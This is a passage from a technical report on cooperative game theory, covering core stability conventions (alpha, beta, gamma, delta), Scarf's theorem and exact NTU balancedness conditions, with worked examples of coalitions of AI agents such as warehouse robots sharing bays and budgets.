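Robert Aumann defined the alpha and beta conventions in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961), for games in which agents cannot transfer payoffs to one another. A coalition is alpha-effective for a payoff vector if it has one strategy that gives every member at least their payoff in that vector, whatever the outsiders do. It is beta-effective if, for each strategy of the outsiders, it has a reply that gives every member at least that much. Tulkens and Chander applied the core to countries that pollute one another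 in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (1997). Chander extended the gamma convention from that setting to games in general in *Cores of games with positive externalities* (2010).

Gutierrez and colleagues describe the beta-core correctly in one passage, but in another they call it optimistic and write that a coalition leaves if it gains under at least one arrangement of the outsiders. Aumann's condition for leaving is much stricter, because the coalition needs a good reply to everything the outsiders might do.

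Aumann gives an example in which alpha and beta differ. Agents 1 and 2 jointly choose one of two options, and agent 3 chooses from the same two. If agent 3's choice differs from the pair's, agents 1 and 2 both get 0. If all choose the first option, agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets −1, and if all choose the second, these payoffs are reversed. The pair can secure 0 for both members if it knows agent 3's choice, by picking the other option, but not if it must commit first, because agent 3 can match its choice and leave one member with −1. The difference disappears if agents 1 and 2 can pay each other, since their total is always 0. More generally, when payoffs are transferable and both sides can randomise, the alpha and beta worths are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The choice that matters for the balancedness test is therefore usually between these two and gamma.

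Chander proves that a coalition's alpha worth is at most its beta worth, which is at most its gamma worth. Moving second under beta can't hurt S, because it can still use the strategy it would have chosen if it moved first, as it does under alpha. S makes its best reply under both beta and gamma, but under beta it replies to the outsiders' most damaging strategy. Higher coalition worths make the test harder to pass because v(N) stays the same, so a game that passes with gamma worths also passes with the other two. The three-agent game fails even with alpha worths, so it also fails with beta and gamma worths.

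### A game whose verdict flips

Suppose three agents can earn 4 together and nothing alone. Any two agents who leave earn 3 if the third doesn't interfere. The third could instead park its robots in the aisle, losing 1 itself and cutting the pair's earnings to 1.

Under the alpha convention, the pair expects sabotage and is worth 1. Weights of 1/2 on the three pairs give a total of 1.5, which is less than the 4 that all three agents are worth together, so the game passes the test. Under the gamma convention, the outsider leaves the pair alone because it would get −1 from sabotage and 0 otherwise, so the pair is worth 3. The weighted total is then 4.5, as in the three-agent game, which is more than 4, so the core is empty.

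With alpha worths, by contrast, a stable division of the 4 units can be very unequal, and any one agent can receive as much as 3. For example, (3, 1, 0) is stable, although agent 3 gets nothing for its work.

Between these extremes, a coalition may be unsure what outsiders will do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let each coalition assign probabilities to the ways outsiders might group themselves, and use the average as its worth. Likewise, if a pair expects sabotage with probability p, its worth is 3 − 2p. The game then passes the test when 1.5 × (3 − 2p) ≤ 4, or p ≥ 1/6, so expecting a one-in-six chance of sabotage is enough to make an agreement stable. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos do not require these beliefs to be accurate, so the agreement may hold only because the agents misjudge one another.

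### Should a coalition expect punishment?

The more harm a coalition expects after leaving, the more agreements count as stable. For example, two identical firms facing linear demand and constant costs might earn 36 in total as a joint monopoly and 16 each if they compete. Either firm could flood the market until the other earned nothing, so each has an alpha worth of 0. Any split of the 36 that gives neither firm a loss is therefore in the core, including (35, 1). In *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, Ray and Vohra (1997) object that a firm would not accept less than its competitive profit, because it can credibly expect that much if it breaks off talks. With gamma worths, a split is in the core only if each firm receives at least 16.

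The alpha-core is often non-empty even if agents cannot pay one another. *On Existence of alpha-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players* (2022) gives an existence result for games in which each agent's payoff is a continuous, quasi-concave function of everyone's choices. Quasi-concavity means an agent likes a compromise between two joint plans at least as much as the worse of the two. Discrete choices, such as H or T in the three-agent game, do not allow such compromises.

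This is a reason for anyone who relies on an agreement among AI agents to be careful with the alpha convention. Using it means assuming that a coalition is cautious, which is optimistic for someone who needs that coalition to stay in the agreement.

The best argument for expecting punishment is that agents may meet again. Aumann considers a game repeated forever, in which agents care about their average payoffs, and shows that the payoffs from its strong Nash equilibria are exactly the beta-core of the game played once. If a coalition leaves, it gains for a round or two, but the outsiders can then punish it forever, so in the long run it keeps only what they cannot take away. AI agents that trade every day are in a similar position. However, a strong Nash equilibrium requires only that the threat would deter a coalition, and the outsiders may not want to carry it out.

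Ray and Vohra see no reason why outsiders should behave in such a "bloodthirsty" way. Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, reject alpha and beta on the same grounds and assume that outsiders jointly maximise their own benefit. Chander quotes an intermediate view from John Harsanyi, who expected each side in a conflict to weigh the harm it does to its opponent against the harm to itself. In the example above, sabotage lowers the outsider's payoff by 1 and the pair's by 2, so Harsanyi's criterion does not rule it out. Gutierrez and colleagues also take an intermediate position. For agents with LTL goals, they use a "strong core" in which outsiders punish only if those of them who had reached their goals still do so.

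Agreements can be stable even when outsiders act in their own interest. Atay and Trudeau study cases in which an agent's revenue depends only on its own action, but other agents can use up some of its options. They prove that the core is never empty in these cases if each coalition expects to choose last, after the outsiders have taken what suits them. For example, suppose three robots each need a loading bay for one period, and their owners pay 3, 2 and 1 respectively for each period until their robot has finished. Serving the robots in that order costs 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. A pair that chooses last gets the second and third periods, which cost it 12, 9 or 7 depending on the pair. Giving each pair a weight of 1/2 yields a total of 14, and the other balanced families of smaller coalitions yield higher totals. The owners can therefore divide the cost of 10 so that no coalition would pay less by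 leaving.

Even if outsiders don't punish a coalition for leaving, its worth depends on whether they stay together. Chander discusses an example by Eric Maskin in which agents a, b and c can produce a public good. Together they earn 24. If only two cooperate, the pair earns 12, 13 or 14, depending on its members, and the third agent gets 9 without contributing. If nobody cooperates, they all get 0. Under the gamma convention, an agent that leaves expects the other two to separate, so it is worth 0 alone. The largest weighted total is then 19.5, from the pairs, which is less than 24, so the game passes. Under the delta convention, the outsiders stay together, so each agent is worth 9 alone. The three agents can then claim 27, which is more than 24, so the game fails. If each agent thinks the other two will cooperate with probability q, it expects 9q alone, and the game passes as long as 27q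 ≤ 24, or q ≤ 8/9.

The gamma assumption looks odd here, because the two remaining agents would lose at least 12 by separating. Chander defends it by modelling coalition formation as a game that repeats until a coalition forms. The remaining agents can refuse to cooperate and wait for the third to return, since all three together have more to share. He shows that when the gamma-core is non-empty, they do this in equilibrium and the grand coalition forms. Maskin reaches a different result by letting agents commit not to join others. In his bargaining procedure, agent a stays alone and gets 9, while b pays c slightly more than 4 to join it and keeps almost 10, so the three earn a total of 23 instead of 24.

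Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, call this difficulty the "prediction problem" and argue that a theory should derive the outsiders' response instead of assuming one. Their 1997 paper does this by imagining that all agents start in one negotiating room and that any group may leave for a room of its own. Rooms can split again but never merge, and the groups in different rooms then compete. A group considering leaving must therefore predict all the later splits. In markets with up to nine identical firms, Ray and Vohra find that full cooperation fails with 5, 6, 7 or 8 firms but can survive with any other number. This contradicts the common view among economists that fully informed agents who can sign binding agreements will always find the most productive one.

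### When working together is less productive

The test compares every weighted total with v(N), so its result is unreliable if v(N) is unrealistic. Game theorists often assume superadditivity, which means that separate coalitions never lose by merging. Chander explains that the grand coalition should do at least as well as any division into groups because its members can choose the same strategies they would have chosen in those groups. Aumann proves that superadditivity also holds for smaller coalitions under both the alpha and beta conventions.

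This reasoning fails if working together has drawbacks of its own. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* accounts for delays, errors, duplicated work and the cost of running each agent. Communication adds to these, because five agents that all talk to one another need ten channels. In the paper's simulation, using all eight available agents achieved only 38.8% of the best possible net value. A simple rule that added an agent only if doing so increased net value achieved 99.5%, using about two agents per task. The simulation used synthetic tasks and no language models, so it shows only how large the effect could be.

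For the test to be useful, v(N) should be the most that the agents can earn under any joint plan, including one that leaves some of them idle or divides them into teams. If v(N) were instead the value produced by all eight agents working at once, the test would often fail because a team of two could earn more. But the eight agents could still agree that two of them will work, six will stand by, and all will share the proceeds.

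Gamma worths can violate superadditivity even when the grand coalition is the most productive arrangement. If a third identical firm joins the market above, the three firms earn 9 each when they compete and 36 in total as a cartel, in the same units. If only two of them merge, the third expands its output and the pair earns 16, less than the 18 its members earned separately. Among the smaller coalitions, the three single firms give the largest weighted total, 27, compared with 24 from the pairs. The game still passes the balancedness test because 27 is less than 36, but a test of such a game must include the families of disjoint coalitions, which can be skipped under superadditivity.

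Agents may also fail to form the grand coalition even when any set of coalitions would gain by merging. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, shows this for bargaining in which a randomly chosen agent makes each proposal. If the grand coalition forms at once, the expected payoffs lie in the core of a game in which v(S) is what S would earn in the bargaining equilibrium. Bargaining theory can therefore supply the worths that the conventions assume, but only for a particular bargaining procedure.

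### What could make agreements bind

The core also assumes that agents keep their agreements. Ray and Vohra state in *Coalition Formation* that they treat enforcement as solved, and Gutierrez and colleagues assume an unspecified outside mechanism. Such a mechanism has to bind any coalition that leaves as well as the grand coalition, because a pair has little reason to abandon a joint plan if either member may then abandon the other.

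The most familiar mechanism is a contract between the agents' owners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 5. A penalty of more than 2 for defecting therefore makes it worse than cooperating when the other agent cooperates. A court can impose the penalty only if someone can prove the breach, which may be difficult when agents make thousands of fast decisions. The owners could instead have each agent place a deposit with a neutral party, which returns it only if the agent complies.

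Deposits can help even if the core is empty, but only if agents pay them before negotiations begin. In the flip example with gamma worths, an equal split gives each pair 8/3, and a pair can earn 3 by leaving. A deposit of 1/6 per agent, lost on departure, cancels the pair's gain of 1/3. A penalty that starts only with the final signature doesn't deter agents from leaving during negotiations, because they can still leave without losing anything.

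Agents may hesitate to commit before the others do. A conditional commitment avoids the risk of being bound alone, because it binds each agent only if all the others commit too. A neutral program can collect the commitments and activate them together once the last one arrives.

Software agents can also let one another inspect their code. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both players then get 3, while a player that submits anything else gets at most 1. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. It is harder to achieve with language models, because reading a model's billions of numerical weights does not reveal how it will behave, and its owner could replace it after the inspection. A short program that controls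 deposits or access to the warehouse would be much easier to check.

These devices also affect what a coalition is worth. If each agent in the flip example can install a program that blocks the aisle whenever the other two leave, sabotage no longer depends on what the outsider wants at the time. Each pair's worth falls from 3 to 1, and the game passes the balancedness test. Inspection also affects the order of moves. A coalition that can read the outsiders' code before acting can choose its reply, as under beta. If the outsiders can read the coalition's code instead, they can choose their reply, which leaves the coalition in the weaker alpha position.

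The ability to commit first can leave even two agents without a stable agreement. Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, give an example in which agents 1 and 2 choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1. Agent 1 earns (1 − x − 2y)x and agent 2 earns (1 − 2x − y)y. If agent 1 commits to x = 1/2, agent 2's best reply is y = 0, and agent 1 earns 1/4. Agent 2 could likewise earn 1/4 by committing first. But the two agents can earn at most 1/4 in total, so no agreement gives each of them the 1/4 it expects from committing first. With alpha worths, each agent alone would be worth 0, and any division of the 1/4 that gives neither a loss would be stable. An operator who gives agents commitment tools should therefore consider restricting the tools to agreements that all parties have accepted, so that agents cannot race to commit first.

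## Testing for stability when payoffs cannot be transferred

The balancedness test compares total payoffs, which are useful only to agents who can divide them. An agent that meets its deadline with an hour to spare can't transfer any of that success to an agent whose task is to keep a fire exit clear.

Sometimes agents can transfer payoffs, but only at a cost or within limits. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* gives the example of two players who work together although only one of them can receive the payment. That player can pass part of it on, but the bank charges a fee, so the more they transfer, the less the pair has in total. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2014) describes three brothers dividing €7.90 in coins from a money box. Their mother insists that the eldest get at least 10/8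 of the middle brother's share, and that the middle brother get at least 8/5 of the youngest's. Money is easy to transfer, but the coins and the rule together exclude most divisions. A company could impose a similar rule on how its agents divide a computing budget.

### What each coalition can achieve

The standard theory places three conditions on V(S), the set of payoff vectors that coalition S can achieve:

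- V(S) is closed, which means that if the coalition can get as close as it likes to a payoff vector, it can also achieve that vector. It must contain some vectors but not all.
- V(S) is comprehensive, which means that if the coalition can achieve a vector, it can also achieve any vector that gives each member the same or less.
- Among the vectors that give every member at least what it could get alone, payoffs cannot grow without limit.

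The second condition adds lower vectors that the brothers could reach only by throwing coins away, which would break their mother's rule. Adding these vectors doesn't change whether a stable agreement exists. A coalition that could block with an added vector could also block with the real one above it, and if an added vector is stable, so is the real one above it, since agents who receive more are no easier to tempt away. The sets don't need to be convex, so the theory covers yes/no choices such as left bay or right bay.

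In the three-agent game, we keep the cautious alpha convention, so V(S) contains what S can guarantee whatever the outsiders do. V({1, 2}) contains only (2, 1) and everything below it. Agents 1 and 2 can force state R, which gives them 2 and 1, but agent 2 gets more than 1 only in state B, and agent 3 can prevent B by always playing T. Similarly, agents 2 and 3 can guarantee themselves at most 2 and 1, and agents 1 and 3 at most 1 and 2. The three agents together can achieve (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1), (1, 0, 2) and (−1, −1, −1), along with everything below any of these.

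### Scarf's theorem

Herbert Scarf extended the balancedness test to games without transferable payoffs in *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967). His condition uses the same balanced families but compares payoff vectors instead of totals. A payoff vector is feasible for a coalition if the coalition can give each of its members the payoff the vector assigns them, whatever it assigns to outsiders. A game is Scarf-balanced if, for every balanced family of coalitions, any vector feasible for all the coalitions in the family is also feasible for N, the coalition of all players. Scarf proved that every Scarf-balanced game has a non-empty core.

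In a TU game, this condition is equivalent to the Bondareva–Shapley test. In the majority vote, for example, the vector (½, ½, ½) is feasible for every pair, because each pair can secure the one unit it needs. The three pairs form a balanced family, but the vector is not feasible for N, which would need 1.5 units, the same amount as the weighted total.

The proof can no longer rely on linear programming, because the sets V(S) may have any shape. Shapley found a geometric proof, which runs roughly as follows:

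1. Take any payoff vector and raise or lower all the payoffs equally, until they reach the highest level at which at least one coalition can still give its members their parts. No coalition can improve on this vector for all its members, since the level could then have been higher.
2. Label the vector with every coalition for which it is feasible.
3. Repeat this for a large simplex of starting vectors, which for three agents is a triangle. On its edges, some agents' payoffs end up so high that no coalition containing them can provide them. Only coalitions of the other agents appear as labels there.
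4. A covering theorem, called KKMS after Knaster, Kuratowski, Mazurkiewicz and Shapley, shows that with such edges, the labels at some point form a balanced family.
5. The vector at that point is feasible for every coalition in a balanced family, so by Scarf's condition it is feasible for N. No coalition can improve on it, so it belongs to the core.

In the three-agent game, the first four steps find the vector (1, 1, 1), whose labels are the three pairs. These steps work in every game, so only the last step can fail.

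Bludov (2026) shows in *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* that the two theorems are more closely related than they appear, because one covering argument proves both linear-programming duality and Scarf's theorem. In the linear case, the labels are the constraints that hold with equality. Balanced weights on these constraints prove that the sponsor from the earlier proof cannot pay the agents any less.

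The covering argument shows that a stable agreement exists without showing how to reach it. Scarf's original proof is more constructive because it follows a path, using a method descended from the Lemke–Howson procedure for finding equilibria in two-player games. Shapley's proof in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (1972) also follows a path. But *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* points out that both proofs involve taking a limit and neither yields an efficient algorithm.

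Any game that satisfies Scarf's condition has a stable agreement, but a game that violates it may have one too. Predtetchinski and Herings (2004), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core*, discuss an example by Louis Billera. Agents 1 and 2 can earn 2 together and split it as they like, but if agent 3 joins them, the best the three can achieve is (1, 1, 0). Members of any other coalition get at most 0. The agreement (1, 1, 0) is stable because agents 1 and 2 already have 2 between them and agent 3 has no way to get more than 0. But the game violates Scarf's condition, because the vector (2, 0, 0) is feasible for {1, 2} and for {3}, which together form a balanced family, and is not feasible for all three agents together. That vector has no bearing on whether (1, 1, 0) is stable.

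### Three versions of the three-agent game

Small changes to the three-agent game show how the two tests can give different results. Version 1 is the original game, in which each agent receives a payoff of −1 per round in the start state P.

In version 2, P pays each agent 1 instead, so the three agents can get (1, 1, 1) by staying there.

Version 3 keeps the original start state and gives each agent a third action, C. If all three play C, the system moves to a new absorbing state that pays (5, 0, 0). Otherwise, C has the same effect as H. No pair can reach the new state alone, and each pair can still force the same state as before, so V(S) changes only for N.

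Version 2 comes from Gutierrez and colleagues, while version 3 and the table are this report's own calculation.

| Version | Weighted total for the pairs | v(N) | TU test | Is (1, 1, 1) feasible for N? | Scarf's condition | Core without transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: original | 4.5 | 3 | fails | no | fails | empty |
| 2: P pays (1, 1, 1) | 4.5 | 3 | fails | yes | holds | (1, 1, 1) |
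| 3: adds (5, 0, 0) | 4.5 | 5 | passes | no | fails | empty |

Scarf's condition holds exactly when N can achieve (1, 1, 1). The vectors feasible for all three pairs are (1, 1, 1) and everything below it, because {1, 3} limits agent 1 to at most 1, {1, 2} limits agent 2 to at most 1, and {2, 3} limits agent 3 to at most 1. N can achieve all of these vectors if it can achieve (1, 1, 1). The condition always holds for the other balanced families. For example, a vector feasible for both {1, 2} and {3} gives at most 2 to agent 1, 1 to agent 2 and 0 to agent 3, which N can provide by going to R.

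In version 2, the TU test gives a false alarm. In P, each pair receives a total of 2 and could force a state that pays it a total of 3. But that state pays one member 2 and the other 1, which the second member already gets in P. Agent 1 would prefer R, for instance, but agent 2 has no reason to help bring it about. So no pair can make both its members better off, and no outcome gives all three agents more than 1. An agent acting alone cannot guarantee itself more than 0, because the other two can force the state that pays it 0.

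This agreement is stable only because the agents cannot pay each other. If agent 1 could pay agent 2 even 0.01, both would gain by going to R, so the agreement would not be stable. An operator who gives such agents a payment channel to make cooperation easier would remove their only stable agreement.

In version 3, the TU test wrongly predicts a stable agreement. With payments, the agents could go to the new state and share the 5 equally. Each pair would then have 10/3, more than the 3 it could secure by leaving. Without payments, the new state gives agents 2 and 3 nothing, so they force B instead and get 2 and 1. The other outcomes are unstable for the same reasons as in version 1. A payment channel would give these agents the stable agreement they now lack.

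When payoffs cannot be transferred, the result of the TU test can also depend on the units in which we record them. Suppose that in version 3 we record agent 1's payoff in units five times as large, so that its 5 becomes 1, its 2 becomes 0.4 and its 1 becomes 0.2. The pairs are then worth 1.4, 3 and 2.2, which gives a weighted total of 3.3. The most valuable outcome for N is now B, with a total of 3, so the game fails the test it passed before, even though the agents and their choices are the same. Scarf's condition and the core do not change with the units, because both depend only on how each agent's own payoffs compare with one another. The TU test's dependence on units matters for AI agents because their payoffs often come from separately designed scoring functions with no common scale.

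Scarf's condition gives the right answer in all three versions, but its failure in versions 1 and 3 does not by itself prove that the core is empty. The core is empty in those versions because every outcome can be blocked by at least one coalition. Suppose the new state in version 3 paid (2, 3, 0) instead of (5, 0, 0). Both tests would give the same results as before, because the total is still 5 and (1, 1, 1) is still not feasible for N. But (2, 3, 0) would be stable, because agent 2 would lose by joining either agent 1 or agent 3, and agent 1 would lose by joining agent 3.

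When N has only a few possible outcomes, it is therefore simplest to skip both tests and compare each outcome with what every coalition can guarantee its members. The core is non-empty exactly when, for at least one outcome, no coalition can guarantee all its members something better. This comparison becomes impractical with many outcomes or coalitions, where a general condition is more attractive.

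### Exact conditions

Billera generalised Scarf's condition in 1970 by letting some members of a coalition count for more than others. In the version that Predtetchinski and Herings use, every coalition, including N, divides one unit of power among its members. A family of coalitions is balanced if we can weight the coalitions so that each agent's weighted power adds up to its power in N. Scarf's condition is the special case in which all members of a coalition have equal power. A game has a non-empty core if it satisfies the condition for at least one fixed division of power.

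The game with the outcome (2, 3, 0) shows how this helps. If agent 2 has all the power in both of its pairs, agent 1 has all the power in {1, 3}, and the three agents share power equally in N, then {3} is the only coalition other than N in which agent 3 has any power. Every balanced family without N must therefore include {3}, which limits agent 3 to at most −1. The family must also include a coalition in which agent 1 has power, which limits agent 1 to at most 1, and one in which agent 2 has power, which limits agent 2 to at most 2. A vector that is feasible for every coalition in the family therefore gives the agents at most (1, 2, −1), and N can improve on that with (2, 3, 0). The condition holds, so a stable agreement exists.

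We gave the power in each pair to the member who would refuse to leave the agreement (2, 3, 0). This choice was easy because we already knew that agreement was stable.

Billera's own example has the stable agreement (1, 1, 0) but violates even this condition for every fixed division of power. The vector (2, 0, 0) violates it if agent 1 has at least as much power as agent 2 in their pair, and (0, 2, 0) violates it if agent 2 has more. Predtetchinski and Herings therefore let the division of power depend on the payoff vector, using a rule Π that assigns a set of permitted power divisions to each vector. Each set must be convex, and if a sequence of payoff vectors and the divisions permitted at them both converge, the limiting division must be permitted at the limiting vector. A game is Π-balanced if N can achieve every payoff vector x that is feasible for all the coalitions in some family that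 is balanced under a power division permitted at x. Predtetchinski and Herings prove that the core is non-empty if and only if the game is Π-balanced for some rule Π.

This is the true counterpart of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, but it is much less useful as a test. To show that every game with a stable agreement x\* passes, Predtetchinski and Herings build the rule Π from x\* itself. For any other payoff vector x and any coalition S, they shift the payoffs of S's members by the same amount until x reaches the edge of what S can achieve, then do the same with x\*. Π permits the power divisions that give the two results the same weighted total. Building Π this way requires already knowing a stable agreement, which makes the test unnecessary.

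Proving that a game has no stable agreement is even harder, because it means showing that every possible rule fails, whereas in a TU game a short list of coalitions and weights is enough. Predtetchinski and Herings credit Hans Keiding and Lars Thorlund-Petersen with an earlier exact condition, from 1987, but using that condition requires constructing an auxiliary game and approximating it by a sequence of other games.

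Bonnisseau and Iehlé independently arrived at a closely related condition in *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores* (2007). They interpret the power division as transfer rates, which measure how much one member's payoff counts against another's when a coalition moves between agreements. These rates are always one to one in a TU game, but they may differ between coalitions and change with the payoffs when payoffs cannot be transferred freely.

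Bonnisseau and Iehlé give an example in which the rates have to vary with the payoffs. Each of three agents can secure 1 alone. Any pair can give either member 2 and the other 1. All three agents together can divide 3 in any way. The only stable agreement is (1, 1, 1), since a pair that leaves can improve the payoff of only one member. But for any fixed rates in the pair {2, 3}, one of the vectors (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) is feasible for a balanced family, and the three agents together can't achieve either because both sum to 4. The game passes if the rates in {2, 3} put all the weight on the member with the lower payoff, which is agent 3 at (1, 2, 1) and agent 2 at (1, 1, 2).

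Such conditions are most useful for proving that every game in some class has a stable agreement, because the structure of the class can suggest suitable rates. Bonnisseau and Iehlé also show that their condition guarantees a core agreement at which the rates balance, which helps to choose among several stable agreements. *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility* (2026) applies their result to traders whose utility can jump when their goods change slightly. An agent with a deadline has similar utility, since it can lose everything by finishing one minute late. Gutierrez and colleagues have a separate exact condition for mean-payoff games, stated in terms of half-spaces.

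### Sharing by lottery

Agents who cannot transfer payoffs may still be able to share chances of getting them. One agent cannot give another the benefit of having met a deadline, but two agents can toss a coin for the only loading slot that would let either finish on time, which gives each a one-half chance of success. If agents care about their expected payoffs, a lottery lets N achieve average payoffs that no single outcome provides.

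In version 1 of the three-agent game, the agents can pick R, B or Y at random with equal probability. Each agent's expected payoff is then (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1, so (1, 1, 1) becomes feasible for N and Scarf's condition holds. The agreement is stable for the same reason as in version 2. Lotteries do not help the pairs, because the outsider can still limit one member's payoff to at most 1. Agent 3 can limit agent 2 by always playing T, agent 1 can limit agent 3 by always playing H, and agent 2 can limit agent 1 by always playing T.

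Lotteries also give version 3 a stable agreement. If the agents choose the state with payoffs (5, 0, 0) with probability ¼, B with probability ½ and Y with probability ¼, their expected payoffs are (1.5, 1, 1). No pair can improve on this for both members, and the three together can't improve on it for everyone. If we count agent 1's payoff twice, agent 2's three times and agent 3's four times, each of the three states in the lottery is worth 10, R is worth 7 and P is worth −9. No lottery over these states can be worth more than 10, so none can give every agent more.

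Weighted totals of this kind also give an exact test, due to Billera (1970), when every V(S) is convex, meaning that each coalition can achieve the average of any two payoff vectors it can achieve. Bonnisseau and Iehlé explain the test in terms of rates. Each coalition S other than N has a rate for each of its members, and w(S) is the highest weighted total that S can achieve at those rates. For any non-negative weights λ(S) on these coalitions, adding up their weighted rates gives a combined rate for each agent. The rates pass if, for all such weights, N can achieve a total of at least ∑ λ(S)·w(S) at the combined rates. The core is non-empty exactly when some choice of rates passes. Under TU, w(S) is finite only if all members of S have the same rate, and the condition reduces to the Bondareva–Shapley test.

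Version 1 with lotteries passes the test, which we can show by counting only agent 2's payoff in {1, 2}, only agent 3's in {2, 3} and only agent 1's in {1, 3}. Each pair is then worth 1, and a single agent is worth at most 0. Whatever the weights, if the combined rates for the three agents are b₁, b₂ and b₃, the smaller coalitions can claim at most b₁ + b₂ + b₃. At the same rates, R is worth 2b₁ + b₂, B is worth 2b₂ + b₃ and Y is worth b₁ + 2b₃. These three values average b₁ + b₂ + b₃, so at least one of them is enough to cover the smaller coalitions' claims.

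A lottery is stable only before the agents see the result. If the draw selects R, agents 2 and 3 would both gain by forcing B instead, just as if the agents had agreed on R from the start, so something has to bind them between the draw and the first move. A neutral program could make the draw and immediately carry out the winning plan. Since R, B and Y are absorbing, no pair could undo it afterwards. The agents must also care about expected payoffs. An agent whose owner needs at least 1 every time, and gains nothing from a higher payoff, would not accept a one-third chance of 0 in return for a one-third chance of 2.

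### Taking turns

In a game that runs forever, agents can also share by taking turns. Gutierrez and colleagues give an example in which two robots each need the other's help to complete their own task. If each insists on its own task, neither gets anything. If they alternate, the system passes through a shared waiting state between tasks, so each robot completes its task once every four rounds and gets a mean payoff of ¼. They need to remember whose task came last, because they must alternate between the two tasks from the same waiting state.

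Taking turns cannot help in version 1, because the system never leaves R, B or Y after entering it, and mean payoffs depend only on states that the system can keep revisiting. Suppose instead that each of these three states lasts one round and then returns the agents to P, which still pays each of them −1. If they visit R, B and Y in turn, each agent collects 2 + 1 + 0 from the three states and −3 from three visits to P, for a mean payoff of 0. This rotation is stable. Agents 1 and 2 could force R every time, which would raise agent 1's average to ½, but agent 2 would still average 0 and so has no reason to join. The same is true of the other pairs. The three agents cannot all average more than 0 either, because their payoffs over any visit to R, B or Y and the preceding round in P sum to 0.

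Unlike a lottery, a rotation needs no special commitment after one agent has had its turn. Whenever the agents return to P, they can expect the same long-run averages as at the start, so no pair has a new reason to leave. This requires the agents to be indifferent to delay and to expect to keep meeting. If the warehouse might close next week, the agent whose turn comes last has good reason to object.

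*On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* studies the fractional core, a more abstract form of sharing. The fractional core contains the payoff vectors that no coalition can improve on and that are feasible for every coalition in some balanced family, whether or not they are feasible for N. Every NTU game has a non-empty fractional core, because the first four steps of the proof of Scarf's theorem always produce such a vector. In version 1, that vector is (1, 1, 1), and each of the three pairs works half-time.

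The usual interpretation is that agents divide their time among several coalitions, but this runs into the scheduling problem that balanced weights have in general. If each pair worked for half a day in turn and earned its payoffs in proportion, every agent would collect 1 + ½ = 1.5 over a day and a half, an average of 1 per day, as in the lottery. Even this works only if the pairs can stop and hand over, which the absorbing states in version 1 prevent. A point in the fractional core is best understood as a suggestion for a repair. It identifies which coalitions would have to share and what each agent could get, but the designer still has to find a way for them to do so.

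### Pooling resources for shared goods

One large class of games satisfies Scarf's condition without lotteries or turn-taking. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* adapts the linear production games described earlier to goods that all the members use. Warehouse agents might pool computing time to build a shared map or a traffic forecast. The goods are still divisible, and making twice as much takes twice the resources. Each agent's payoff is a weighted sum of the quantities produced, and the weights can differ between agents. The agents cannot trade payoffs because everyone in the coalition gets the same map.

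The paper proves that if no agent dislikes any of the goods, the game is Scarf-balanced, so a stable agreement exists. The proof follows the one for market games. If a payoff vector is feasible for every coalition in a balanced family, the agents can combine the coalitions' production plans using the balancing weights, and their total resources are enough to carry out the combined plan. The plans of the coalitions that contain agent i together give it at least its payoff in the vector. The other coalitions' plans cannot lower this payoff, since agent i dislikes nothing they make. The grand coalition N can therefore give every agent at least its payoff in the vector.

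The combined plan may not be stable. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each have one unit of budget and a favourite good, which is worth 1 per unit to that agent and nothing to the other. A third good is worth ⅔ per unit to both. Combining their separate plans gives each agent 1, but spending both units on the third good gives each 4/3. A mediator who only combines the agents' individual plans could miss the one kind of project that makes cooperation worthwhile.

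If an agent dislikes one of the goods, the guarantee no longer holds. The paper's example has three agents with one unit of budget each and two goods that cost the same. Agents 1 and 2 value the first good at ⅔ per unit and the second at ⅓. Agent 3 values the first at −⅔ and the second at ⅓. Agents 1 and 2 can leave, spend their two units of budget on the first good and get 4/3 each. To keep them from leaving, the three together must make at least one unit of the first good, which leaves agent 3 with at most 0. But agent 3 could get ⅓ by making one unit of the second good alone, so the core is empty.

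This result assumes that a coalition is affected only by what it makes itself, which is odd for goods that everybody uses. If agents 1 and 2 left and made two units of the first good, those units would presumably harm agent 3 too, leaving it with ⅓ − 4/3 = −1 on its own instead of ⅓. Under the alpha convention, agent 3 would then have no reason to reject the payoffs (4/3, 4/3, 0), which all three can achieve by making one unit of the first good and two of the second. Agents 1 and 2 also could not both do better by leaving, so the agreement would be stable. Stability therefore depends on what a departing agent expects the others to do, as in the example of the saboteur in the aisle.

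Finding a stable plan can be difficult even when one is sure to exist. The paper proves that checking whether a given proposal is stable is co-NP-complete, even with a single resource and no disliked goods, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Its algorithm starts with the best plan for some overall goal and looks for a coalition that could block it. If it finds one, it adds a constraint that rules out that plan but no stable ones, then finds the best remaining plan. When a game has no stable agreement, the constraints can become contradictory. In the example with the disliked good, this happens after two steps, and the contradiction shows which demands conflict.

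The paper tests this algorithm on the Chicago bus network. The players are the city's 77 community areas, each with a budget equal to the fares its riders pay, and the goods are the frequencies of 499 bus lines. A line's value to an area depends on how many of the area's riders live and travel within walking distance of the stops. No line has negative value to any area, so a stable plan must exist, but the algorithm had not reached one after 100 rounds. The solver still found coalitions that could raise every member's payoff by a factor of about 1.5 when the goal was to help the worst-off area, and by a factor of about 2 when the goal was to maximise the riders' total benefit.

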